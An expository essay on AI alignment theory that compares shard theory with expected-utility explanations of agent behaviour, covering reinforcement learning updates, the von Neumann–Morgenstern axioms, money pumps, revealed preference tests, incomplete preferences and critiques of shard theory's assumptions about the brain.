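# Shard theory and utility functions as explanations of behaviour

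## Two ways to explain what an agent does

Shard theory is an account of how reinforcement shapes the decisions of people, animals and artificial neural networks. According to the theory, a trained agent has many learned influences on its choices, called shards, each active only in certain situations. The older account, standard in economics and decision theory, explains an agent's behaviour by a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Researchers who study advanced AI care which account is better because the two lead to different predictions of what a trained system will do in situations its training didn't cover.

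A shopper might walk the long way round a supermarket to avoid the sweets aisle, because she knows she would buy sweets if she went down it. On the utility account, she values her health and dislikes fighting a craving. The aisle would bring the craving on, and she would rather walk a few extra steps than either give in or resist. On the shard account, her past has left her with one influence that favours buying sweets, which is set off by the sight of them, and another that favours health, which is active while she plans her route. At the entrance only the health influence is active, and the detour keeps her from seeing the sweets, which would set off the other.

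Quintin Pope, who set out shard theory with Alex Turner in 2022, discussed a nearly identical case in 2023 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The host, Daniel Filan, had brought up people who keep Oreos out of reach. Pope argued that someone with one fixed utility for eating an Oreo and another for being fit would just balance the two, and would gain nothing by hiding the Oreos. This is true if those are the only utilities in the model. A defender of the utility account can reasonably reply that people find temptation unpleasant, so the discomfort should count as negative utility, as in the shopper's case above. But the value of not eating the Oreo then depends on whether the Oreo is in view, and a critic may ask how many such additions can be made to a utility function before it becomes a list of situations.

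### Reward, policy and context

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, and the training process then uses a signal called the reward to strengthen or weaken the computations that produced the action. This changes the agent's policy, the learned mapping from what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. In a modern system, a neural network implements the policy, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights.

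Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. To put numbers on it, suppose that the robot is holding a wrapper and can either bin it or drop it on the floor. The network gives each action a score, the scores start out equal, and so each action has a probability of 50 per cent. The robot happens to bin the wrapper and the trainer presses the button, which counts as a reward of 1. A policy gradient method, the family of algorithms that Turner's essay is about, then changes the weights θ by

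Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is a step size, R is the reward, and the last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more probable in situation s. If the two scores are themselves the weights and the step size is 1, this rule raises the score for binning by 0.5 and lowers the score for dropping by 0.5. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, binning now has a probability of about 73 per cent. A second rewarded success would raise it to about 82 per cent. If the trainer had not pressed the button, R would have been zero and the weights would not have changed.

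A real network uses the same weights for many inputs, so the change also affects behaviour in situations similar to the one that was rewarded. The reward enters the calculation only as a multiplier on the update. Turner relies on this when he argues that trained agents will not, in general, pursue reward.

It also explains why Turner wants to keep reward and utility apart. In his view, a utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas a reward is an event in training that alters the agent. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard textbook, which he quotes, defines reinforcement learning as learning which actions to take in which situations to maximize a numerical reward. A reader can easily conclude from this definition that the reward function describes what the agent wants.

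An agent's world model is its learned representation of how things are and what its actions would lead to. The shopper uses hers to plan around an aisle she cannot yet see. Context means the inputs that reach a decision-making circuit, including thoughts and memories as well as the outside scene. In the interview, Filan, who is a vegan, objected that an abstract principle governs what he orders from a menu, which does not look like a reflex set off by food. Pope answered that a person's own train of thought can be the trigger, and that the decision it influences can be what to think next. Shard theory therefore has room for principles and long-range plans, although its usual examples (juice, lollipops, pizza) can make it seem to reduce people to bundles of habits.

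### Three readings of "has a utility function"

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that stays the same regardless of what the agent is looking at or thinking about. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each number by the outcome's probability and adds the results. Suppose a walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 7 and taking it has a value of 8, so she takes it. If the chance is 10 per cent, leaving it has an expected value of 9, so she leaves it. Only the forecast changed between the two cases, and her values stayed the same. Behaviour that varies with the situation is therefore not evidence against a utility function until one has accounted for what the agent knew.

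People who say that an agent "has" a utility function may mean any of three things, and much of the argument about shard theory arises because people switch between these meanings.

Someone who says that an agent maximizes a utility function may mean only that some utility function describes its behaviour. This is always true. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, for any history of behaviour, one can write down a function that rates it above all others. Pope makes the same complaint using rocks and bricks, which maximize their compliance with the laws of physics. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates an argument by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, in two premises: every behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not every behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that fitting a utility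 function to a system does not show that the system has goals in the ordinary sense. The *Comment* accepts the logic but holds that Shah overlooks a real connection between goals and coherence, which means making choices that fit together as if they served one consistent set of preferences.

A utility function is testable only if it is fairly short, it refers to things in the agent's world model, and its proposer fixes it before seeing the next choice. Shard theory needs the same kind of constraints. If any passing thought can count as context, a theorist can explain every surprising act by adding another trigger, and the theory becomes as untestable as the utility function that rates actual history highest.

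A far stronger claim is that the agent computes a utility function, meaning that it contains values for outcomes and a process that searches for the actions with the best expected value. Some machines, such as conventional chess programs, do work like this. They score possible positions and search for moves that lead to high-scoring ones. An enormous table that listed such a program's move for every position would play identical chess, and the same utility function would describe both, but only the program would compute it. If the rules for the knight changed and someone entered the new rule, the program would search again and find new moves that lead to high-scoring positions, while the table would still give the old moves.

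Pope offers a contrasting example. Researchers can sometimes rewrite a neural network as an optimizer that minimizes a mathematical quantity called its energy function and gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The rewritten network is fully an optimizer, but someone who inspected the energy function would learn no more about the network's preferences than from the raw weights. Pope concedes that defenders of expected utility would reply that utility functions, unlike energy functions, range over states of the world. That reply seems fair, but the example still shows that someone can find optimization inside a system without learning what the system's goals are.

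Another claim is that an agent will come to act as if it had a utility function, whatever it is like now. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a version of this against Shah. An agent whose choices are inconsistent gives up things it cares about, so by its own standards it has a reason to become more consistent. The formal background is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which gives the conditions under which choices fit a utility function. Grace's argument does not require that the agent store values for outcomes. If neuroscientists found nothing like a table of utilities in the shopper's brain, they would refute the claim about what she computes, but not the claim about how she will come to act.

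### Where shard theory came from

Turner was unhappy with the utility-function view before shard theory existed. In a September interview with AXRP (2021), he called objective maximization "an unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from a powerful AI. His reasons came from his paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. An AI that maximizes over outcomes considers every outcome it could bring about and picks the one that ranks highest under its rule, and he had come to distrust that global perspective as a starting point for design.

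The theory appeared in *Shard Theory*, a series of twelve posts by Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith (2022) on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Pope opened the series in July 2022, and its central essay, on human values, followed in September. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice from CHAI, illustrates the idea with friendship. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. The person ends up with an influence on their decisions that favours the friend's company when the friend is near.

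David Udell, who worked with the group that summer, wrote in *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) that the programme aims to explain the systematic relationship between an agent's reinforcement schedule (which events bring reward, and when) and the values the agent learns. An answer would let engineers predict an agent's values from its training plan and perhaps choose a plan that produces the values they want. Udell wrote that the attempt was "probably not going to pan out", and he listed human phenomena that the theory could not yet account for, such as the way people get better with age at learning from old mistakes.

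Udell's reason for studying people to answer a question about machines is that humans are the only known example of generally intelligent agents that learn by reinforcement. Pope gave Filan two other reasons. The modest one is that anybody who wants an AI to respect human values should know what those values are and how they arise. The ambitious one is that the best way to give an AI good values may be to reproduce the process that gave them to people. He compared this to copying an old painting. A photograph captures the visible surface better than a second painter could, but it misses the brushwork, the smell of the paint and anything else that nobody thought to record. A second painter who works by the same process as the first will reproduce some of those features without trying. Pope thinks human values also have many features that nobody has thought to record.

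Filan objected that a camera gives much finer control than a paintbrush, and that engineering an AI toward a stated target might therefore work better than imitating childhood. Pope agreed that the analogy fails here. In his view, AI has no equivalent of the camera, because only deep learning has produced capable systems.

The strategy depends on how similarly brains and language models learn. Pope holds that both learn mostly by predicting their next input, with a smaller amount of reinforcement to direct what they have learned. He also holds that the data determine what a learner picks up far more than the design of the network does. Filan pointed out that children and language models receive very different data, so on Pope's own premises they should turn out differently. Pope replied that people born blind have much the same moral values as everyone else, despite a large gap in their experience,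 which suggests to him that morality is easy to learn from varied data. But this example is weaker evidence than it seems, because blind and sighted people share the inborn circuitry that determines what they find rewarding, and they grow up in the same families. A language model has neither that circuitry nor that upbringing.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Everyone accepts that human choices are inconsistent, but the two views first disagree about why. On the utility account, the inconsistencies are scattered deviations from fairly stable preferences, caused by errors or by drawbacks that the observer has missed. Shard theorists expect them to follow a pattern that depends on what rewarded the person in the past, and in which situations. Some of their examples do not separate the two views. Udell describes a student who turns down the best law school that admits her because she fears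 it would make her an egotist, and he finds this mysterious if her utility function is fixed. But an agent with settled values would also have good reason to avoid an environment that it knew would change them. The utility account does struggle to explain why a law school could change her values in the first place.

Someone who expects training to produce a single goal need not expect that goal to be reward. Udell names two rivals to shard theory: that the agent always ends up pursuing reinforcement itself, and that it ends up pursuing one more or less random proxy that correlated with reward during training. Turner's essay illustrates the disagreement with an example. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things equally. A single-goal theorist expects the agent to settle on one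 of them, while a shard theorist expects some of each, with the one that prevails depending on the surroundings.

Shard theorists disagree about whether agents become more coherent as they become more capable. Udell writes that shards are what utility functions look like in agents with limited brains, which could never hold a ranking of all possible worlds. He says that if the shards bargained perfectly, the result would resemble maximizing one blended utility function. Pope once believed something similar, but by 2023 he thought the bargaining would take too much computation, because the agent would have to predict every context it would meet to weight each shard properly. He had also come to think that expected utility was the wrong way to describe values at all. Grace's argument is a stronger objection to Pope's view than to Udell's, since Udell could accept most of it.

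The two explanations call for different ways of forecasting what an AI system will pursue. If one utility function governs the system, a forecaster should try to identify it and then ask what a very capable agent would do to maximize it. A small mistake in the function can be ruinous, because a strong optimizer pushes toward whatever extreme the mistake permits. If shards govern the system, the forecaster needs to find out much more, including the training history and what triggers each shard. But getting the system's values partly right is then worth something. Udell expects that a system with a few humane shards among many strange ones would still bargain for some of what people care about. Pope claims less for the theory. He concludes from it that current kinds of training can produce real values, but he does not think it guarantees good ones, since some humans are evil.

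## The case for a single utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions will choose as if to maximize expected utility. The conditions, or axioms, concern preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any option whose outcome is uncertain, such as leaving home without an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give the axioms in their usual form. For any lotteries L, M and N:

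1. Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
3. Continuity: if the agent ranks L above M and M above N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M for certain and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
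4. Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it still prefers L when both options carry the same chance of giving N instead.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose an agent prefers L to M, and a coin toss decides whether it gets the one it chooses. On heads, it gets N whatever it chose. Its choice matters only on tails, so it still has reason to choose L.

According to the theorem, preferences meet all four axioms if and only if some function u ranks the lotteries as the agent does and gives each lottery the value

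u(L) = p(x₁)u(x₁) + p(x₂)u(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)u(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes and p gives their probabilities.

The numbers come from the agent's own choices. To find the 8 that the walker assigned to staying dry while carrying her umbrella, an observer sets her best outcome at 10 and her worst at 0, then looks for the chance of rain at which she doesn't mind whether she takes the umbrella. For her it is 20 per cent. Leaving the umbrella at home then gives her an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, so carrying it must be worth 8.

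The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant would not change her choices. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 20 gives 120, 100 and 20. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. So it is meaningless to say that carrying the umbrella is 80 per cent as good as having free hands. The numbers also don't measure pleasure, and they can't be used to compare her with anyone else. They summarize what she would choose, so it would be a mistake to say that she takes the umbrella because it has a utility of 8.

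An outcome can also be a whole history. This matters for shard theory because an agent whose choices depend on its past may then still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe an agent that can reach the same place by two routes and must then decide where to go next. The axioms allow its preference at that point to depend on the route it took. Ruling this out takes a further axiom, which they call memorylessness. An even stronger axiom yields the simple sum of rewards that reinforcement learning normally uses.

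### The money pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, opens Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why an AI would care which formalism is popular with academics. The usual answer is that an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will sometimes give up things it values for nothing.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay more than a dollar to get the preferred option in each pair. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C in exchange for A and a dollar. The agent accepts, since it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar, and the agent accepts both. It now has A again but is three dollars poorer. If its preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the cycle.

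The agent could escape the cycle by refusing the third swap, but it would then be turning down something it prefers even after paying the asking price. An observer could also count A at the end as a different outcome from A at the beginning, but any behaviour fits some utility function if outcomes can be redefined this way.

Inconsistent probabilities expose an agent to the same kind of loss. Someone who gives rain and no rain a 60 per cent chance each should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets a dollar back whatever the weather. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a person's stated probabilities avoid every such sure loss exactly when they obey the laws of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) measures how incoherent a system's probabilities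 are by the size of the best available bet against it.

### What purchases reveal

Nobody can observe an agent's preferences between all possible lotteries, so economists developed tests that need only a finite record of choices, usually purchases at known prices. A shopper who buys one basket when another was cheaper reveals that she prefers the one she bought.

Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2. A shopper buys two apples and four loaves for $10, although four apples and two loaves would have cost $8. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and two loaves for $10, although Monday's basket would have cost $8. On each day she could have bought the other basket and had $2 left to spend. No utility function on which more is better can account for both purchases, because Monday's basket would need both a higher and a lower utility than Tuesday's.

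The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this prohibition to chains of any length. Suppose one purchase reveals that the shopper likes basket 1 at least as much as basket 2, another that she likes basket 2 at least as much as basket 3, and so on to the last basket. Then she must never buy the last basket when basket 1 is strictly cheaper. Anyone who maximizes a strictly increasing utility function will obey GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a set of purchases satisfies GARP, the shopper could have been maximizing a continuous and strictly increasing utility function (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). One can also choose this function to be concave, which roughly means that further units add less and less utility.

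Afriat's theorem also gives a practical method. The test looks for a utility number u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ · (xˢ − xᵗ)

Here x is the basket, p is the list of prices, and λ can be read as the value of an extra dollar to the shopper on that occasion. The inequality means that another basket can be better than the one she bought by at most its extra cost multiplied by λ. A computer can quickly find such numbers or establish that none exist.

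Without the requirement that more is better, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every basket the same value would fit any purchases. Even with it, many utility functions usually fit the same record. The test can also be too easy to pass. If one day's budget allows everything that another day's budget allows and more, a shopper who spends all her money cannot violate GARP across those two days.

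Few real shoppers pass a demanding test perfectly, so economists score how close they come. The most common score is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. Under this index, a rejected basket counts as evidence of preference only if it cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent, and the score is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper above spent $10 each day and rejected a basket that cost $8, so her score is 0.8, where 1 normally means full consistency. A money pump index instead measures how much money a trader could extract from her. A trader who bought each basket on the day it cost $8 and sold it to her on the day she paid $10 would gain $4 on her $20 of spending.

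Andrews describes a drawback of each measure. The efficiency index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Money pump indices avoid that problem, but a tiny change in what someone buys can make them jump. A perfect score on either measure would not show what the agent's goals are, since a system can pursue terrible goals consistently.

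### Preferences as choices and as states of mind

Afriat's test involves no claim about what the shopper was thinking. Many economists also favour a behavioural reading of preference itself, on which to prefer coffee to tea is to choose coffee, or to be disposed to choose it, when both are available. Most philosophers of decision theory favour a mental reading, on which a preference is a desire or an overall judgement that causes the choice and provides the person's reason for it.

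Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists. Someone may drink coffee on most mornings but skip it when she is late, or when her flatmate would get none. If a modeller treats "I drink coffee" as a single outcome, the coffee drinker's choices look inconsistent. The modeller therefore has to use much narrower outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning when she isn't late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a separate mental attitude to each of these. When we explain what the coffee drinker did, we mention a few broad desires, such as her liking for coffee and her wish to be on time. Thoma concludes that the preferences in the model describe a pattern of choice, from which we can work out the broader desires behind it.

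A shard theorist could accept all of this. Thoma's broad desires look a little like shards, although she doesn't say where they come from. Evidence that many separate influences produce a person's choices would count against only the mental reading.

### Prediction without the mechanism

The best practical argument for a single utility function is that it lets an observer predict what a competent agent will do in situations nobody has seen it face. Suppose a courier wants to deliver parcels by noon as cheaply as possible. An observer who has only recorded his routes can predict that he will take them again, but one who knows what he wants can predict that he will use a new bridge the day it opens if it saves him money, and go back to the old road if the bridge toll doubles. She doesn't need to know whether he plans his route with a map, with a phone or by asking other drivers.

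Utility functions are also compact. If there are four possible outcomes, one can set the utility of the best at 1 and the worst at 0, which leaves two numbers to find. Those two numbers determine the agent's choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over the four outcomes. A list of situations and responses would need a separate entry for each pair of lotteries.

Thoma thinks the behavioural reading is attractive mainly because it treats the causes of choice as a black box. People sometimes act out of habit, on impulse or after long thought, and researchers have used the same formal tools on rats, pigeons and monkeys. If the choices are consistent, the theory applies however they came about. This is convenient for predicting advanced AI systems, because researchers understand little of what happens inside them.

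But the behavioural reading doesn't guarantee that a pattern will continue. The table of chess moves matched the chess program only until the rules changed. Predicting that the courier will use the new bridge assumes that something in him responds to cost and delivery times, and will keep doing so when the roads change. Competence is good evidence for this, because a courier who has already delivered his parcels despite floods and strikes probably isn't following a fixed list of routes. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that have succeeded against many different obstacles, and weaker for a system that has performed well only in its training conditions.

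### Does a competent agent need a utility function?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet the axioms, a utility function represents them. It doesn't show that any real agent has such preferences. The money pump is meant to show that agents that are good at getting what they want do have them. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the full argument. The argument is that violating any of the axioms leaves an agent open to a money pump, and that highly capable AI systems will not be open to money pumps, so such systems will satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximized expected utility.

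The first premise fails for the continuity axiom. Bales imagines an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or smaller still. This may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, and no one has found a series of trades certain to leave it worse off.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, made a more general complaint in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). For about fifteen years, he wrote, people in AI safety had cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is liable to pursue a strategy worse than another available to it unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley says no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, contains nothing about strategies or losses.

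One can also use "coherence theorem" more loosely, to mean any result that connects avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour with some kind of consistency. De Finetti's theorem is a coherence theorem in that sense. But the looser usage doesn't answer Thornley's objection, because someone still has to show that avoiding losses requires all the axioms at once.

Most of the dispute concerns completeness. Someone choosing between a job as a teacher and a job as a carpenter may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 on the teacher's salary would decide it. Very often it wouldn't, and in that case her preferences are incomplete. An agent with incomplete preferences might prefer A to A−, which is A minus a dollar, and have no preference between B and either of them. It may swap A for B, since it has no reason to refuse, and later swap B for A− for the same reason, which leaves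 it a dollar worse off. But it didn't have to make either trade, and it can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied to this line of thought in *Why Not Subagents?* Wentworth had once believed that incomplete preferences were harmless, but he changed his mind. The two of them imagine sharing a pizza and trading it for another only when both prefer the new one. Their utilities for the three toppings that matter are:

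| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either other topping, because one member always vetoes the trade. A single utility function can't represent these vetoes as ties, because anchovy would then have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, while pepperoni must have more than mushroom.

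Wentworth and Lorell point out that David and John would do better with a contract. John agrees to sometimes trade mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to sometimes trade anchovy for pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. If the contract shifts ten percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility. The same reasoning applies if David and John are two parts of one agent. An agent whose preferences are incomplete in this way has a reason to commit itself to more complete ones, and it can keep gaining by doing so until a utility function represents its preferences.

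*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges weak points in its argument. Its two pizza eaters think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade, and the argument assumes that both expect the same offers. In a comment, Thornley objected that the argument considers only one way to decide with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a set of proofs written in 2023, supports him. It proposes that an agent should look ahead, consider whole plans, and reject any plan that is worse than another it could have followed. Such an agent would never trade A for B intending to end up with A−. The proofs show that the agent avoids sure losses, even under uncertainty, while its preferences stay incomplete.

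The author argues that the agent need not come to behave as if its preferences were complete, even after many decisions, and compares it to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will arrive, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. If options that the agent never considered turn up later, its past choices can fill in some of the gaps in its preferences, but the number of options it cannot compare permanently limits how far this goes.

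These results seem to me to be missing only one thing that Wentworth and Lorell have.

Their argument also covers a short-sighted system whose preferences a designer or a training process shapes in advance. That shaping could fill gaps in the system's preferences, even though a far-sighted agent would have no need to fill its own. The question matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build an AI that lets people shut it down. Bales suspects that a successful money pump for completeness exists when the aim is only to model behaviour, but he doesn't argue the point.

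He also disputes the premise that capable systems will avoid money pumps. Company boards compete in ruthless markets, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Alice and Bob may outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol may outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice may outvote Bob for Z over X. Rivals rarely profit from this, because running a money pump requires knowing the victim's preferences and controlling the goods, and a swindler will usually find it easier to lie. Perfect consistency also requires calculations that become intractable when an agent represents the world in fine detail, and the agent might do better to put that effort into learning about the stock market.

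Bales reaches a weaker claim, similar to Grace's view that incoherent agents have a reason to become more coherent. He expects competitive pressure and training to push AI systems some way towards maximizing expected utility, most strongly in the situations they meet most often or where others are likely to exploit them. Such a system would be largely compatible with shard theory. Its choices would closely fit one utility function in familiar situations, but an observer who used that function to predict its choices elsewhere could be badly wrong.

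## The case for context-triggered patterns: how shards form and combine

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions about the brain. CHAI traces them to reinforcement learning and to predictive processing, the neuroscientific view that the brain constantly predicts its inputs.

The first assumption is that most of the brain's circuits start out random. It applies mainly to the cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. Genes determine the large-scale layout, such as which region receives signals from the eyes, but the initial connections within a small patch of cortex follow no useful design. Pope and Turner call such circuits "locally" random.

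They also assume that the brain does self-supervised learning, in which it predicts what it will sense or think next and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Udell gives the example of guessing what is at the edge of your vision and then looking. This kind of learning gets feedback all day, whereas rewards come too rarely to teach a random network much about a complicated world.

The third assumption is that the brain also does reinforcement learning. Inborn circuits outside the cortex respond to simple events, such as the taste of sugar, by strengthening the thoughts and movements that led to them. These circuits are too crude to recognize a lollipop across the room, and they have no access to what the cortex has learned about lollipops.

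### How a baby comes to want juice

A newborn doesn't know what juice is. She has a few reflexes and otherwise moves more or less at random. One day her hand closes on a juice pouch, the straw ends up in her mouth, and she tastes sugar. Her brain then strengthens some of the computations it was just running. The problem of which ones to strengthen is called credit assignment, and Udell suggests the inborn solution might be as simple as strengthening whatever was active in the last 30 seconds but not just before then.

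In those 30 seconds the baby may have seen the pouch, reached for it and kicked her left foot. The crude rule strengthens the kick along with the reach. But on other occasions kicking will get her nothing, while reaching for pouches will keep getting her juice, so the reach grows stronger and the kick either fades or survives as a tic. When a juice pouch is in the middle of her view, she now reaches for it almost by reflex.

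Meanwhile, she is building a world model through prediction. She learns that objects still exist when she looks away and that pouches come from the kitchen, so her brain can now represent juice that she can't see. If she remembers a pouch behind her, happens to turn round and gets a drink, the reward strengthens the link between "juice behind me" and turning. Her behaviour no longer depends on a particular patch of colour in front of her. Udell describes a similar chain in which crying brings a lollipop close enough to set off the reaching reflex, so the reward strengthens the crying as well as the reaching.

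Later she can consider an action before taking it. When she thinks of toddling to the kitchen, her world model predicts a juice pouch there. That prediction activates the same influences that seeing a pouch would, and they push her towards the plan. When such plans lead to juice, the reward strengthens the planning too.

By this stage she has other learned influences, such as one that favours playing with toys and one that favours the company of adults. She can't both go to the kitchen and stay with her toys. Pope and Turner say that the shards then bid, meaning that they push for or against the plans under consideration. The juice shard bids for plans that her world model predicts will lead to juice, and may bid against others.

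A shard can bid to influence plans without strategic reasoning. In a baby, for example, the bid may just be a memory of how juice tastes. If recalling the taste at the right moment has often led her to the kitchen, reward will have strengthened her tendency to recall it at such moments. Shard theory gives no reason to expect her brain to start influencing her plans in some other way that it has never tried, however well that might work.

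The resulting shard aims at juice rather than reward because reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it. The baby saw, remembered or thought about juice, and then tasted sugar. She had no concept of her own reward circuits, so she had no thoughts about them for the reward to strengthen. As with Turner's litter robot, the reward only set the size of the change. If a surgeon gave her a button that set off her reward circuits directly, she would at first have no inclination to press it, though she might well acquire one after pressing it by accident a few times.

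This argument explains why the baby doesn't pursue reward, but not why she would pursue juice in particular. Sweetness, pouches and the adult who hands them over also preceded the reward. Udell expects the baby to come to pursue all of these to some degree, because each one she can represent helps her find a little more reward. "Juice shard" is therefore shorthand for several influences with overlapping targets. The argument is also weaker for a learner that already understands how its rewards work, because such a learner can think about reward before getting any.

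### Can genes shape values?

Most of the scientific criticism has concerned the first assumption. In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory revives the idea that the mind is a blank slate, and that research on heredity contradicts it. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that genetic differences account for. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically made little difference. Moral, political and religious values are all partly heritable, and the heritability of political values is about 40 per cent.

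Miller also pointed out that researchers often find genetic influence increasing as people grow up, whereas one might expect it to fade if genes supplied a few reward circuits at birth and experience did the rest. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and some heritable values, such as what people look for in a partner, appear only at puberty or later.

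Turner replied that these findings are compatible with the theory. He noted that mathematical ability is heritable even though evolution probably didn't wire mathematics into the brain, since our ancestors had little use for it. Genes could instead affect how quickly a region of the brain learns, or how its neurons first connect. He also thought reward circuits could differ between people or change over a lifetime.

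His reply answers the evidence as Miller presented it. A heritability of 40 per cent describes differences within a population, not the share of anyone's politics that genes specify. Genes that made company more rewarding to some children than to others would produce such differences through learning. They could also help explain why family matters so little, since two sisters with different reward circuits would have different reinforcement histories in the same house. But this defence makes the theory harder to use, because it requires knowing how rewarding a person found their experiences as well as what those experiences were.

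The two sides disagree more deeply about what genes can do at all. Pope and Turner argue that genes couldn't directly install a fear of death, because each brain learns the concept of death for itself and may store it in a different place. Miller answered that, by this logic, evolution could never have produced a spine or a retina. I don't find this convincing, because

a spine forms in much the same place in every embryo, whereas the location of a learned concept depends on what the brain has learned.

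Jan Kulveit, who had earlier written about minds as collections of agent-like parts, made a better objection. Animals sought mates long before they had complex brains, so evolution only needed to connect the newer, learning parts of the brain to older control systems, many of which work through chemicals in the blood. It did not need to find the concept of sex in the cortex. Pope and Turner can accept some of this, since the reward circuits in their theory are also an inborn influence on learning. The dispute is then about how many such connections there are and how much they specify. Turner has said that his account of how reinforcement builds shards could still hold without the first assumption, but that he would then look for other sources of human values.

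### What counts as a shard

Pope and Turner define a shard as a set of learned, context-triggered influences on decisions that grew from similar past reinforcement events. A subshard is one component of a shard. The baby's tendency to reach for a pouch in front of her is a subshard of her juice shard, and her tendency to turn round for one behind her is another. A newborn's sucking reflex isn't a shard because she didn't learn it, even though it affects what she does in one kind of situation.

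In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who wasn't part of the group, condensed the theory into nine theses:

1. An agent consists of shards, or at least we can model it well that way.
2. Most shards concern things in the agent's world model, such as juice, and not raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what a trained agent pursues.
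5. Shards that pursue goals strategically will come to control the agent.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path its training took, and relatively little on the design of its network.
7. Trainers can reliably shape an agent's final values by varying what they reward and when.
8. Goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit in new situations of a goal that the trainers didn't intend, isn't a problem that AI developers must solve separately.
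9. The theory is a good model of how people form values.

The juice example mainly supports the first four of these claims, and someone could accept all four while doubting that trainers will ever control the outcome.

Chan had reservations about every thesis. On the sixth, he agreed that early accidents can matter. A simple learning program that starts with low reward estimates for every route, and always takes the route with the highest estimate, may forever repeat the first one that earns a reward. But he doubted that the design of a network matters so little. When researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, a transformer (the design behind most language models) used three to five wave frequencies, while a simpler kind of network of similar size used up to 50. The transformer's frequencies also varied with its random starting point. If chance affects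 how a network does arithmetic, it may also affect which values a network acquires, which would make the seventh thesis harder to defend.

His most basic complaint was that the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one. He was unsure how to identify shards in a neural network, or even in himself. The verbal definition doesn't settle which reinforcement events count as similar, so one researcher could attribute a single juice shard to the baby while another attributed separate shards for pouches, cups and sweetness, and they would have no way to decide who was right.

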